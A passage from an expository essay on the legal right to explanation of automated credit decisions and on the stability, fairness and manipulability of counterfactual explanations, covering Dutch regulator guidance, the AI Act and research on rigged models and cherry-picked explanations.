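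Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example of opaque models, though PPC Land reports that some neural networks can be made partly transparent. The AP believes that no technique yet explains opaque models sufficiently. Before an organisation deploys one, it must work out whether it will be able to explain the model's decisions at all. Digital Policy Alert concludes that organisations using opaque models are unlikely to meet their duties.

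This is in tension with the original case for counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues recommended because they work without opening the model. A lender can usually find some valid flip for an opaque model, but the AP's position implies that a valid flip is not always an adequate explanation. The reason may be that opaque models, as the AP describes them, are non-linear and non-monotone, so a change that helps one applicant may do nothing for another who is nearly identical. If so, the AP is right to ask for more. But the ruling holds only that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. It does not say that the organisation must give up a model it cannot explain, which is the practical conclusion the AP has drawn.

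The draft also covers organisations that ask a language model to explain its own decision. The AP does not accept the answer as a valid explanation, because the model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation is correct but does not describe how the model arrived at 3. The AP relies on a 2024 paper for the general claim that language models cannot explain themselves. Other researchers have tested this claim by asking models what change would reverse their answers.

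The AP cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. In the AP's example of a bad explanation, a customer learns that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In its better example, she learns that the amount she asked to borrow had the most influence on the refusal. This is still only a principal reason, of the kind American lenders give, and does not tell her how much less she should have asked for.

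The AP allows organisations to limit an explanation to protect a real trade secret or to prevent a demonstrable risk of manipulation, but a general worry about either is not enough. They must still explain as much as they can, say that they have held something back and why, and tell the person that she can complain to the AP or go to court. The duty to explain as much as they can follows closely from the ruling. Telling her that something is missing also helps accountability, because she then knows what to ask a judge for.

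The AP wants organisations to choose their explanation techniques while they design a system, decide how staff will present the results, and review the process regularly. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) similarly builds on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by design. The kind of check that the Vienna expert had in mind requires early planning, because a firm cannot produce a year of scores under one calculation rule if it never recorded which rule it was using.

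The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the notice for the AP's workshop at a privacy conference that month, says the authority will publish its guidance later in the year. The text may change before then, and even a final version would be one authority's reading of the law, which a court could reject. The guidance will also help only people who know their rights, and in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

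### The AI Act and the future of Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. A person can obtain from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* compares this text with the GDPR's and observes that lawyers argue about such phrases while overlooking how technically difficult it is to explain a model's outputs.

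Article 86 adds most where a human actually makes the decision. If a bank employee weighs a score against other evidence and then refuses a loan, the GDPR's right may not apply, because the decision is neither fully automated nor mainly dependent on the score. The bank could still owe an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 covers only systems that the Act lists as high-risk, which include many used to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK, who has a right under the GDPR, would gain little from it. Like the GDPR, Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals.

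The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. According to the National Law Review, amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so it is unclear whether its date moved too. But it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so if someone relies on it before December 2027, the deployer is likely to argue that the classification has not yet taken effect.

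Overlapping rights can cause confusion. In a letter available through the government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) commented on a proposed consumer credit article that would give borrowers a "clear and comprehensible explanation". The GDPR's Dutch text entitles people to "useful information" about the logic of an automated decision. The AP thought the difference harmless as long as nobody regarded a creditworthiness assessment as an automated decision under Article 22. Since *SCHUFA*, it can count as one, so a borrower could have two rights, worded slightly differently, to an explanation of the same refusal.

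The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to EU digital law, would change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in Article 22. The Dutch government warned in November 2025 that some of the package's amendments went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection. Negotiations were still under way when PPC Land reported on the AP's draft in April 2026. Article 15(1)(h) guarantees information about the logic of decisions that fall under Article 22, so if lawmakers narrowed that category, some customers could lose the right that CK won, even if Article 15(1)(h) stayed the same.

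## Whether near-identical applicants get the same explanation

None of these laws requires a lender to give nearly identical applicants the same explanation, and even an honest lender with a simple scorecard might give them different ones. On the version of the scorecard that counts income euro by euro, the woman who earns €40,000 has 8 points, and the smallest change that would get her the loan is two more years in her job. Suppose a second woman has also missed one payment and held her job for three years, but earns €39,000. She has 7.8 points, so the lender refuses her too.

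| Change to the second woman's data | New score | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years in the job | 9.8 | Refusal | 0.5 |
| Two more years and €1,000 more income | 10 | Loan | 0.57 |
| €11,000 more income | 10 | Loan | 0.73 |
| Three more years in the job | 10.8 | Loan | 0.75 |
| No missed payment | 10.8 | Loan | 1 |

The distances use the original spreads of €15,000, one missed payment and four years. If the lender's program changes only one entry at a time, it will give the first woman an explanation based on her job and the second woman one based on her income. If the program can combine changes, its explanation for the second woman will be that she needs two more years in her job and €1,000 more income.

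A one-euro difference in income would have been enough to change the explanation. An applicant on €39,999 would still fall just short of 10 points after two more years in her job, so her smallest single change is a raise of €10,001. The explanation changes because the scorecard counts only full years. If it counted parts of a year, the second woman would need 2.2 more years in her job, and the two explanations would be almost the same.

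### A test in five steps

Someone with access to the system could find out how often this happens:

1. Define near-duplicates before computing any explanations. For a loan, the definition might be the same file with an income up to €1,000 higher or lower. For a language model, it would include rewordings of the prompt.
2. Create near-duplicates of each refused applicant, and keep those whom the system also refuses.
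3. Apply the first applicant's flip to each near-duplicate, and record the share of decisions it reverses.
4. Run a fresh search on each near-duplicate. Record how many factors the two explanations share, as a fraction of all the factors that appear in either, and how much the two changes differ in cost.
5. Report the results separately for applicants close to the decision boundary.

Here is the test on four near-duplicates of the first woman, with a program that changes one entry at a time:

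| Income | Score now | Score after two more years | Smallest single change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €39,000 | 7.8 | 9.8 | €11,000 more income | 0.73 |
| €39,500 | 7.9 | 9.9 | €10,500 more income | 0.70 |
| €40,500 | 8.1 | 10.1 | Two more years in the job | 0.50 |
| €41,000 | 8.2 | 10.2 | Two more years in the job | 0.50 |

The change that flips this applicant's decision also works for half of the near-identical applicants. The two who earn more than she does have the same factors in their explanations as she has in hers. The two who earn less share none of her factors, and they need a change 0.20 or 0.23 larger than hers to flip their decisions.

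The definition in step 1 takes judgement. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* that people sometimes want an explanation to respond to small changes. For example, a slight difference in temperature may be what matters in a study of how climate change affects sea turtles. If a lender could choose its definition after seeing the results, it would be tempted to call any difference between two applicants important when their explanations didn't match.

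In step 3, the result can depend on how the lender words the change that would flip the decision. "€10,000 more income" would get the first woman a loan but leave the second on 9.8 points, too few for a loan. "An income of €50,000" would get both women a loan. The tester has to decide whether the lender promised a loan for a €10,000 increase or for reaching €50,000.

Applicants near the boundary need separate figures because small differences have a large proportional effect there. Someone with 9.8 points needs €1,000 more income, and someone with 9.6 needs €2,000, so a difference of €1,000 doubles the required increase. Step 2 will also discard many of these applicants' near-duplicates, because the system approves them. An average over all applicants would hide both effects.

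### Luck in the search

Two explanations may differ because of the model or because of the program that searches for explanations. Wang and colleagues list several causes in the program, including random starting points, random sampling, the step size and the rule for when to stop. They add that these programs keep no record of the explanations they have already given. An applicant who has spent a year acting on one explanation may therefore return and get a different recommendation.

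Computers generate their random choices from a number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same choices. The tester can therefore run one applicant's file many times with different seeds. Nothing else has changed, so any variation is noise from the search. She can then fix the seed and compare near-duplicates, and most of the remaining differences will come from the shape of the model. (Not quite all, because a search that follows slopes can start from the same point for two similar files and still get stuck in different places.)

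A lender can fix the seed to diagnose the problem, but doing so doesn't solve it. If the program gives an applicant one of five arbitrary answers, a fixed seed ensures only that she gets the same one every time.

An exact solver leaves less to chance. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, used one on a random forest, in which ten decision trees voted to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. The solver looked for a case with the opposite label in a small neighbourhood around the patient's data. If it proved that none existed, the program enlarged the neighbourhood by 1% and tried again. The first flip it found was therefore within about 1% of the smallest, measured by the size of the neighbourhood. The last neighbourhood may still contain several flips, so the factors reported can depend on which one the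 solver finds.

### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first systematic comparisons of counterfactual explanations for near-identical cases. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, they find the counterfactual for a case, alter the case slightly, and find the counterfactual for the altered version. They define instability as the expected distance between the two counterfactuals.

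By "counterfactual" they mean the changed file, not the change itself, which affects the instability they measure. If the lender's program can combine changes, both women end up with the same file, with €40,000 and five years in the job. Their instability is zero, although one of them has to find an extra €1,000. If the program changes one entry at a time, the first woman's file ends at €40,000 and five years, and the second's at €50,000 and three years. Those files are 1.17 apart, although the women's original files were only 0.07 apart.

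Artelt and colleagues altered their cases by adding random noise from a bell curve, adding random noise within fixed limits, or setting some features to zero. If the noise pushed a case across the decision boundary, they kept it and searched for the change that would push it back. This departs from step 2 of the test above and means their results mix changes of explanation with changes of decision.

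As a remedy, they proposed using plausible counterfactuals instead of the closest ones. Their search also requires the changed file, x′, to lie where cases with the desired outcome are reasonably common, meaning that the estimated density of those cases at x′ is at least a threshold δ.

The experiments compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones on three standard data sets, covering wine chemistry, breast tumour measurements and images of handwritten digits. The models were softmax regression (a linear method), decision trees with at most seven levels of questions, and a method that learns a few prototypes and assigns each case to the class of the most similar one. This table gives the median distance between the counterfactual for the original case and the one for its noisy copy, as a range across the three models. The noise column gives the average distance between a case and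 its noisy copy, which is calculated from the number of features and is not a result of the experiments.

| Data | Features | Size of the noise | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 24 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable in all nine combinations of data and model. The size of the benefit varied a lot. It was about 74% to 83% on the wines, but only 4% to 8% on the tumours and 9% to 14% on the digits. Plausible counterfactuals also stayed ahead when the experimenters masked up to half of the features, although those results fluctuated more. (A lender would hardly call a file with half its entries blanked out a near-duplicate.)

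The noise column shows that, for the wines and the tumours, the closest counterfactuals were about as far apart as the cases themselves. Most of the measured instability therefore probably came from the noise the experimenters added, so these results are weak evidence that a small change in a case causes a large change in its explanation.

Artelt and colleagues also studied a linear model with d features, where the second case is the first plus bell-curve noise with a variance of 1 in each feature. They proved that the expected squared distance between the two cases' closest counterfactuals is d − 1. The search moves both cases straight to the same boundary, which cancels the noise in that one direction and leaves it in all the others. They call this a "curse of dimensionality", because instability grows with the number of features. But the expected squared distance between the original cases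 is d, so the counterfactuals are slightly closer together on average than the people were. Both people also have to change their features in the same proportions, so the formula, though correct, doesn't describe two people getting conflicting advice.

Plausible counterfactuals do seem to give similar people more similar explanations, probably because the density requirement draws them towards the same group of typical successful applicants. But both women might then be told to match a typical successful applicant, with €60,000, four years in the job and no missed payments, when much less would have got them the loan. The published comparison measures how far apart the counterfactuals are, but not how much more people would have to change to reach them.

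### Why the smallest change has no slack

In the small test above, the change that flipped the first woman's outcome failed for both near-duplicates who earned less than she did. We should expect this whenever a change takes the original applicant exactly to the cut-off.

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, studied a related problem, in which people try to follow an explanation but miss its target because of inflation, delays or bad luck. They altered the file the person was trying to reach, not the one she started with, but both changes have the same effect in step 3. The first woman's flip leaves the second woman with €39,000 and five years in the job. The first woman would end up with the same figures if her pay fell by €1,000 while she waited.

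Virgolin and Fracaros separate the features that someone must change under an explanation from those she must keep the same. They call it a setback when she falls short on a feature she is supposed to change. They prove that if the recommended change is the smallest that flips the decision, any setback prevents the flip, because otherwise a smaller change would have been enough. If the first woman reapplies after only one year, she can at least repair the setback by staying in the same job for one more year.

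A setback in a feature she was supposed to keep unchanged can be worse. If she misses another payment during those two years, she loses 3 points and can't undo it.

They tested this on data about credit risk, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending, using a random forest and a neural network for each. For every explanation they drew 100 random mishaps from ranges they considered realistic, such as savings 10% above or below the plan. They admit that experts would have chosen better ranges.

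Searches that ignored mishaps rarely found robust explanations by chance, though this depended on the data. With random forests, these searches came within 5% of the robust explanation in 84% of cases on the house-price data, but in only 4% on the income data. Recovering from a mishap typically raised the total effort to between five and ten times what the explanation had implied, and on the income data it could exceed a hundred times. On the reoffending data, mishaps that altered features meant to stay the same often left no permitted way to reach the original target.

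When nothing went wrong, following explanations designed to allow for mishaps took between one and seven times as much effort. Setbacks were easy to plan for because only the largest one matters. Mishaps in the features to keep were harder because a medium-sized one can do damage that a large one doesn't, and the researchers could check only a random sample.

A lender could apply the same remedy to near-duplicates by adding a margin. If it tells the first woman that she needs two more years and €1,000 more income, the advice works for her and for all four of her near-duplicates. That is no longer the smallest change, and the lender should say so. A lender that always gives the exact minimum will do badly in step 3, whatever model it uses.

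### Explanations that have to jump

A margin can't stop the factors in an explanation from changing between near-identical applicants, and with some models no method can. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for attributions, which give each feature a number for its importance. The proof also covers counterfactuals, because the change to each feature can be written as a number too. The first woman's numbers would be 0 for income, 0 for missed payments and +2 for years in the job.

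One of their examples came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In their version, a program rejects the picture unless the average brightness of the person and that of the background differ by at least 78 shades of grey. Suppose a man's face has a brightness of 120 and he can change only the background. If the background is at 119, the smallest change that gets the picture accepted is to darken it to 42. If it is at 121, the smallest change is to lighten it to 198. Two photographs that nobody could tell apart therefore get opposite explanations.

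Fokkema and colleagues require an explanation to be recourse sensitive and continuous. It is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get the result she wants by moving her data no further than some limit, the list points in a direction that gets her there. If several directions work, the list can point in any of them, and its length as a vector doesn't matter. The explanation is continuous if a tiny change in the data never makes the list change abruptly.

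To see why these requirements conflict, suppose the man can shift the background by at most 80 shades. At 117 he can succeed only by darkening it, so the number for the background must be negative. At 123 he can succeed only by lightening it, so the number must be positive. If the number changes smoothly, it must pass through zero somewhere between 117 and 123. But a zero means he should leave the background alone, even though he could have succeeded by changing it. The theorem shows that for any limit on how far people can move, and almost any goal that depends only on the model's output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

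Minimal flips always guide recourse, so they cannot always be continuous. Under mild conditions, they can change abruptly between near-identical applicants only where two or more flips tie for the smallest. A randomly chosen applicant almost never sits exactly on a tie. Fokkema and colleagues warn that this is not reassuring, because everyone close to a tie has near-duplicates on the other side of it, and in extreme cases every applicant could be close to one.

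The theorem establishes only that such models exist. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the closest flip is unique and moves smoothly if the accepted cases form a convex set, meaning that every case on a straight line between two accepted cases is also accepted. They assume that people can change any feature, and they measure distance in a straight line. Linear models meet the convexity condition, but adding a single squared term can bring the conflict back, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most decision trees and neural networks. *ElliCE* (2026) also uses a convex formulation to guarantee a unique and stable answer, though mainly to protect people against changes to the model.

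So if a lender's linear scorecard gives near-identical applicants different explanations, the theorem isn't the reason. The two women's explanations differed because the scorecard counted only full years, or because the program didn't combine changes. The choice of distance can also create ties that the theorem doesn't require. If the lender sets the spread for time in the job at 3 years, gaining a point takes exactly the same distance through income as through time in the job. If we ignore the rounding to full years, every applicant then has a tie, and the program can report either factor.

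For people who can change only one feature, Fokkema and colleagues worked out exactly which models allow a continuous explanation. Roughly, everyone who has recourse must fall into groups, one for each feature and direction of change, so that no two groups touch, and few realistic models would meet this condition.

The theorem also applies only to explanations that give one direction. If the railway had told the man that he could make the background much darker or much lighter, it could have sent the same letter for both photographs. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving more than one direction, but only as a preliminary thought. They think that when an explanation can't be both useful and continuous, it should be useful.

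### From a point to a region

Several groups have looked for explanations that cover more than a single point, though not all were trying to solve this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method from 2024 that returns a region in which every counterfactual is valid. The program proposes a region, looks for a point in it that fails, rules that point out and tries again. For the first woman, the region might be any raise between €11,000 and €15,000. The same range would work for the second woman, who would then earn at least €50,000.

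Wang and colleagues get a similar effect by using fixed targets. They assume that experts can supply a normal range for each feature, and they move abnormal values only to the nearest end of that range. A patient with a body mass index of 40 is given a target of 24.9, and so is a patient with 39.8, because the range is the same for both. The program then lists every irreducible set of these changes that flips the decision. If the lender's normal ranges were at least €50,000, no missed payments and at least six years in the job, both women would get the same list, and any one of its three changes would be enough to flip the decision. If the range for the job began at five years, the second woman would lose that item. The method therefore needs ranges with some slack and experts who agree on them.

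Regions can also describe the model instead of advising a person. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for a region of inputs that is both sufficient and necessary for a given range of outputs. They score a candidate region by multiplying the share of cases inside it that get the output by the share of cases outside it that don't. Suppose 90% of applicants with at least €50,000 and no missed payments get loans, and 70% of all other applicants are refused. That region scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

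Near-duplicates on the same side of that rule's edge get the same explanation, so the rule is more stable than any search around one applicant, but it is also less accurate. Chen and colleagues say that the exact region a neural network accepts is usually too irregular to interpret, so they approximate it with a simple shape that is right with high probability. In the example, the rule would be wrong for one in ten of the people it covers. The rule also doesn't tell a refused applicant the smallest change that would get them accepted. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) instead uses regions to study predictions that people can't change.

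### When a jump is unfair

Artelt and colleagues regard instability as a kind of unfairness because they argue that individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, should apply to explanations as well as decisions. They imagine two applicants with similar finances, one of whom is told they need a slightly higher income while the other is told they need a much higher income and several other changes. Wang and colleagues give a similar example where one person needs a small raise and the other needs a degree and a better job.

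The obvious reply is that the explanations differ because the smallest changes that would flip the outcomes differ. For the man with the darker background, darkening it further really is the smallest change that would succeed. If the lender or the railway gave matching explanations anyway, it would tell someone to make a larger change than necessary just so the explanations looked consistent.

Both sides have a point, but a step in Artelt and colleagues' mathematics shows that their loan example can't come from the shape of the model alone. The second woman can make up the €1,000 that separates her from the first, then make the same change as the first woman. Her smallest change can therefore be at most 0.07 larger than the first woman's 0.5, and the table at the start of this section gives 0.57. The same argument shows that under any model, if the search is exact and people can combine changes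 freely, near-identical applicants may be given different factors to change, but their smallest changes must be similar in size.

When the explanations for two near-identical applicants differ greatly in cost, something other than the boundary caused the gap. The search may have missed the smallest change for one of them, and the lender has no excuse for giving that applicant a larger one. The program may have ruled out combinations, as it did when the second woman's cost rose to 0.73. Or the applicants may differ in something they can't change, such as age. In that case the gap is real, and someone should ask whether the model ought to use that feature. A lender could also deliberately train a model to produce such gaps.

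The distance may also be a poor guide to effort. Two explanations can describe changes of equal distance even though one change is earning a degree and the other is getting a small raise. The argument about distance does not rule this out, and the complaint of unfairness seems strongest in such cases.

Where only the factors change abruptly between near-identical applicants, the reply about shortest routes is right but doesn't justify giving each person a single route. Close to a tie, the alternatives require changes of nearly the same size. The man whose background is at 119 must darken it by 77 shades or lighten it by 79. The railway could tell him about both options in one more sentence, and the lighter background may be easier for him if he has a white wall at home.

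Some jumps are best read as a warning about the data. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, describe cases where the change that flips the output is smaller than the precision of the feature's measurement. Morales and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees this in a patient's results should consider repeating the test or ordering a more precise one. Similarly, if a lender rounds incomes to the nearest €1,000 and an applicant would have got the loan with €200 more income, the lender should check her payslips again before telling her to earn more.

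## A lender that trains its model to look fair when explained

A search may find changes of very different sizes for two near-identical applicants by accident, but a lender can also train its model to produce such a gap. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that do this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. In their loan example, a standard search finds changes of similar size for a refused man and a refused woman. Adding half a year to the man's age leads the same search to a much smaller change for him. A lender could add the half-year to men's files before running the search, and so give men easier advice than women.

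The auditor Slack and colleagues had in mind would miss this. For each applicant the model refuses, she measures how much the search changed the file to get an approval, then compares the average for men with the average for women. If the two averages are close enough, the model passes. She runs the search on the real files, so she never sees the smaller changes that would also lead to approval.

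The trick works on gradient-based searches, including the 2017 one. Such a search moves downhill from the applicant's own file and can get stuck at a local minimum. In a model that hasn't been rigged, searches from two files with ages half a year apart usually reach the same result. In the rigged model, a search from the man's real age leads to a large change that flips the decision, while a search from half a year older leads to a small one.

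### The training objective

Slack and colleagues trained their models for other goals besides accurate predictions, and pursued them in two stages. Write δ for the hidden shift, such as half a year of age, and C(x) for the changed file that the search returns when it starts from x. The model's output f is the probability of the good outcome, so the target is 1. The first stage chooses the shift and the weights together to make this sum small:

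prediction error + average of (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average of d(x, x + δ)

Both averages are over refused men. The first pushes the model to approve these men once someone has shifted their files, and the second keeps the shift small. The next stage holds the shift fixed and adjusts the weights again to minimise:

prediction error + men's average of d(x, C(x + δ)) + (women's average of d(x, C(x)) − men's average of d(x, C(x)))²

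The middle term reduces the change needed to flip men's decisions when the search starts from their shifted files. The last term is the square of the auditor's measure, so the model is trained to pass her test. A side condition requires that men need smaller changes from their shifted files than women need from their ordinary ones.

To do this, the program must calculate how C(x), the point where the search stops, moves when the weights change. Slack and colleagues used the fact that the slope is zero at the stopping point both before and after a small change in the weights. That is enough to calculate how far the point moves, so the lender doesn't need to know how the search program works inside.

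### Equal on paper

They trained neural networks on two data sets. One covers German borrowers, with women as the protected group and seven numerical features in the search. The other has 99 features of American communities, and the model predicts whether a community has violent crime. There the protected group is communities with a black majority, and the good outcome is a low-risk rating. This table gives the average distance to the flip in the crime data:

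| Search | Majority-black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the shift | Gap the auditor sees | Gap in an honest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 search | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| A variant with a different distance | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Prototypes (drawn towards real approved cases) | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| DiCE (returns several flips) | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 24.4 |

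With the 2017 search, the hidden shift cut the change needed to flip a favoured community's outcome by a factor of 20. With the other searches, it cut the change by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5. For the 2017 search, the shift added up to less than one standard deviation across all 99 features. The manipulated models were between 77.9% and 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for the model trained without manipulation.

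The honest models had the larger gap in every row, so an auditor choosing between the two by this measure would pick the rigged one. The rigged model closed the gap partly by increasing the size of the change reported for everyone. Under the 2017 search, the average reported change for majority-black communities was 22.7 in the honest model and 35.7 in the rigged one, so these communities got worse advice even though the gap was smaller.

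Requiring plausible counterfactuals would not have helped much, because the trick also worked on the prototype search, which is meant to produce them. Slack and colleagues checked how many counterfactuals were outliers among approved cases. The rigged model's reported counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic than the normally trained model's, and the hidden ones, which required smaller changes, were more realistic.

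On the German loans, the shift roughly halved how much men had to change to flip their decisions, but these results are less reliable because some of the printed figures don't add up. For the prototype search, the averages are 10.51 for women and 13.98 for men, but the stated gap is 0.06. The tables for both data sets also give results after the shift only for the favoured group, so they don't show whether the same shift would have helped the protected group equally. If it would have, the discrimination would lie in whose files the lender chose to alter.

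### Would near-duplicates expose it?

The distances after the shift are measured from the real files, not the shifted ones. The smaller changes would therefore have flipped the decision for the favoured communities even without the shift, and the changes the auditor saw were about 20 times larger than necessary. An exact search would have found the smaller changes.

The five-step test on near-duplicates could also expose this trick if the tester keeps a list of the files she discards in step 2. A new search on a shifted file would return a much smaller flip, which step 4 records. But step 2 discards near-duplicates that the system approves, and the first stage of the training pushes shifted files towards approval, so they may never reach step 4. If a near-duplicate is approved, the difference between it and the applicant's file is itself a valid flip. This is normal for an applicant close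 to the boundary, whose reported flip will also be small. If the applicant's reported flip is large, either the search failed or the lender is hiding something.

The test would fail to detect the trick if the near-duplicates differed only in income and the shift was in age. Adding random noise isn't a reliable way to find the shift either, because with 99 features, noise as large as the shift would typically move a file only about a tenth as far in the shift's direction. A test on women's files alone might find nothing. A lender that knew which near-duplicates the tester would use could also train its model to pass the test on those.

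A sudden drop in the size of the change an applicant needs doesn't prove intent, because networks trained without manipulation also have local minima. Stronger evidence would be a single small shift that helps most of the men who were refused loans. An auditor with full access to the model could search for such a shift by running the first stage of the training with the weights frozen, though Slack and colleagues did not try this.

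They tried three defences. One was to start the search somewhere other than the applicant's file. They trained a new rigged model against each alternative starting point. With the 2017 search on the crime data, the advantage fell from 20 times to 17 when the search started from the average approved case, to 4.3 when it started at random, and to 1.2 when it started from the applicant's file plus random noise. On the German loans, random starts did better than noise. But with the search variant on the crime data, random starts raised the advantage from 2.3 times to 7.4, so noise seems the safer choice.

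The rigged model trained against noise was only 75.3% accurate. This low accuracy is mostly a problem for a lender that cheats, because adding noise to a search doesn't change an existing model's predictions. For an honest lender, the drawback is that noise can make an applicant's explanation vary from run to run.

Another defence was to let the search change fewer features. Reducing the number from 99 to 59 eliminated the small hidden changes that flipped the outcome, with little loss of accuracy. But someone may leave out the features that would reveal discrimination, as a search for recourse would have done in the Finnish case. The last defence was a smaller network. Using a quarter of the parameters made the trick much weaker but lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%.

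The lender also has to know which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because public agencies often publish their tests, but they left open whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another. Replacing counterfactuals with lists of important features would not remove the problem, because *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) found both vulnerable. Training on counterfactuals also has honest uses, as in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which reuses them as extra training examples to make a model harder to fool and its explanations more plausible.

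### Choosing a convenient flip

Rigging a network takes skill, and a lender could more easily compute several valid flips and send the one it likes. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define cherry-picking as sending one flip when another available flip ranks higher under the lender's own criterion. In their example, a lender tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Changing only her sex would also have got her the loan. The lender had said that it preferred flips with fewer changes, so it broke its own rule to hide its use of sex.

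Asher, Paul and Russell gave a similar warning in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (2020). In their example, a bank truthfully tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned €100,000, but a man with her salary would have got it. They think an adequate explanation has to expose such a bias. Russell also co-wrote the 2017 proposal.

A lender can hide the role of sex in a decision without breaking its rule for choosing explanations, if it picks the rule after seeing which explanation each rule would select. Hinns and colleagues imagine a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 on a temporary contract. The model's decision would flip if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were a woman of 31 earning €26,000 on a permanent contract. The first alternative changes two entries and the second changes three, so a lender that prefers fewer changes has to reveal that sex mattered.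 If the lender instead measures straight-line distance on rescaled data, which is also a respectable criterion, the second alternative is closer (1.025 against 1.044), and the explanation can leave sex out.

Hinns and colleagues used American census data to test whether an auditor could catch such a lender. Their lender ran DiCE ten times per person with different seeds and avoided flips that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. If the lender claimed to choose the closest flip, the auditor could rerun the code and see that the claim was false. When it instead claimed to choose the flip with the fewest changes, checking the first ten people revealed nothing wrong, but eight of the first hundred had received a worse flip than the rule required.

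Detection gets harder when the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared searches that could change any feature with searches that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted search flipped the outcome with fewer changes on average. A lender that hides bias may therefore appear to give better explanations than one that doesn't. Hinns and colleagues also proved that someone who sees only the explanations and can assume nothing about the model or the method cannot detect cherry-picking.

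### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that we should expect this behaviour. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate program produces after the decision. When engineers debug a model, or a company helps doctors use its diagnostic tool, everyone wants the most informative explanation. But when a bank refuses a customer a loan, she may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank has a motive to send her one she can't use.

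They identify four choices that let the bank influence the result: the explanation method, its settings (such as the distance measure), the model itself, and the reference data. On a German credit data set with 20 features, they found more than 100 different changes that would each flip the decision for a given person. When they compared two models of similar accuracy on those data, fewer than half the changes that flipped one model's decision for a typical person also flipped the other's. On breast tumour data, many changes to a single measurement flipped a linear model's prediction, but none flipped a random forest's.

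Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't fault the bank for giving the wrong one. This seems right when the bank is choosing among valid flips, but an examiner can expose a false flip by running the model once. The bank's and the customer's interests also conflict less than the paper's example suggests if she only wants to plan, since banks earn money from people who come back and qualify. Their interests do conflict if she wants to complain. Bordt and colleagues add that people learn to trust experts by testing their explanations over time. But a refusal letter may be the customer's only exchange with the bank, so the bank loses little by misleading her.

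In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that giving people explanations they can act on may lead to a related danger, "explanation hacking", and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. For example, advising the Finnish applicant to move house would not have helped him understand his refusal.

### Explaining is not justifying

A lender that sends every valid flip still hasn't justified its decision. A counterfactual explanation changes the applicant's data and leaves the lender's rule alone, but to question the rule we have to change it and leave the data alone. If a missed payment took off 1 point instead of 3, the woman with the scorecard would have had 8 − 1 + 3 = 10 points and got the loan. No search through changes to her file would show this. To defend the 3-point penalty, the lender would need evidence about repayment, and perhaps an argument that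 a milder penalty would cost it too much.

Some lawyers think data protection law requires a justification of automated decisions rather than an account of how the system reaches them. Bordt and colleagues cite Hildebrandt for this view. They also cite Kaminski and Urban, who want people to be able to challenge the normative grounds of a decision.

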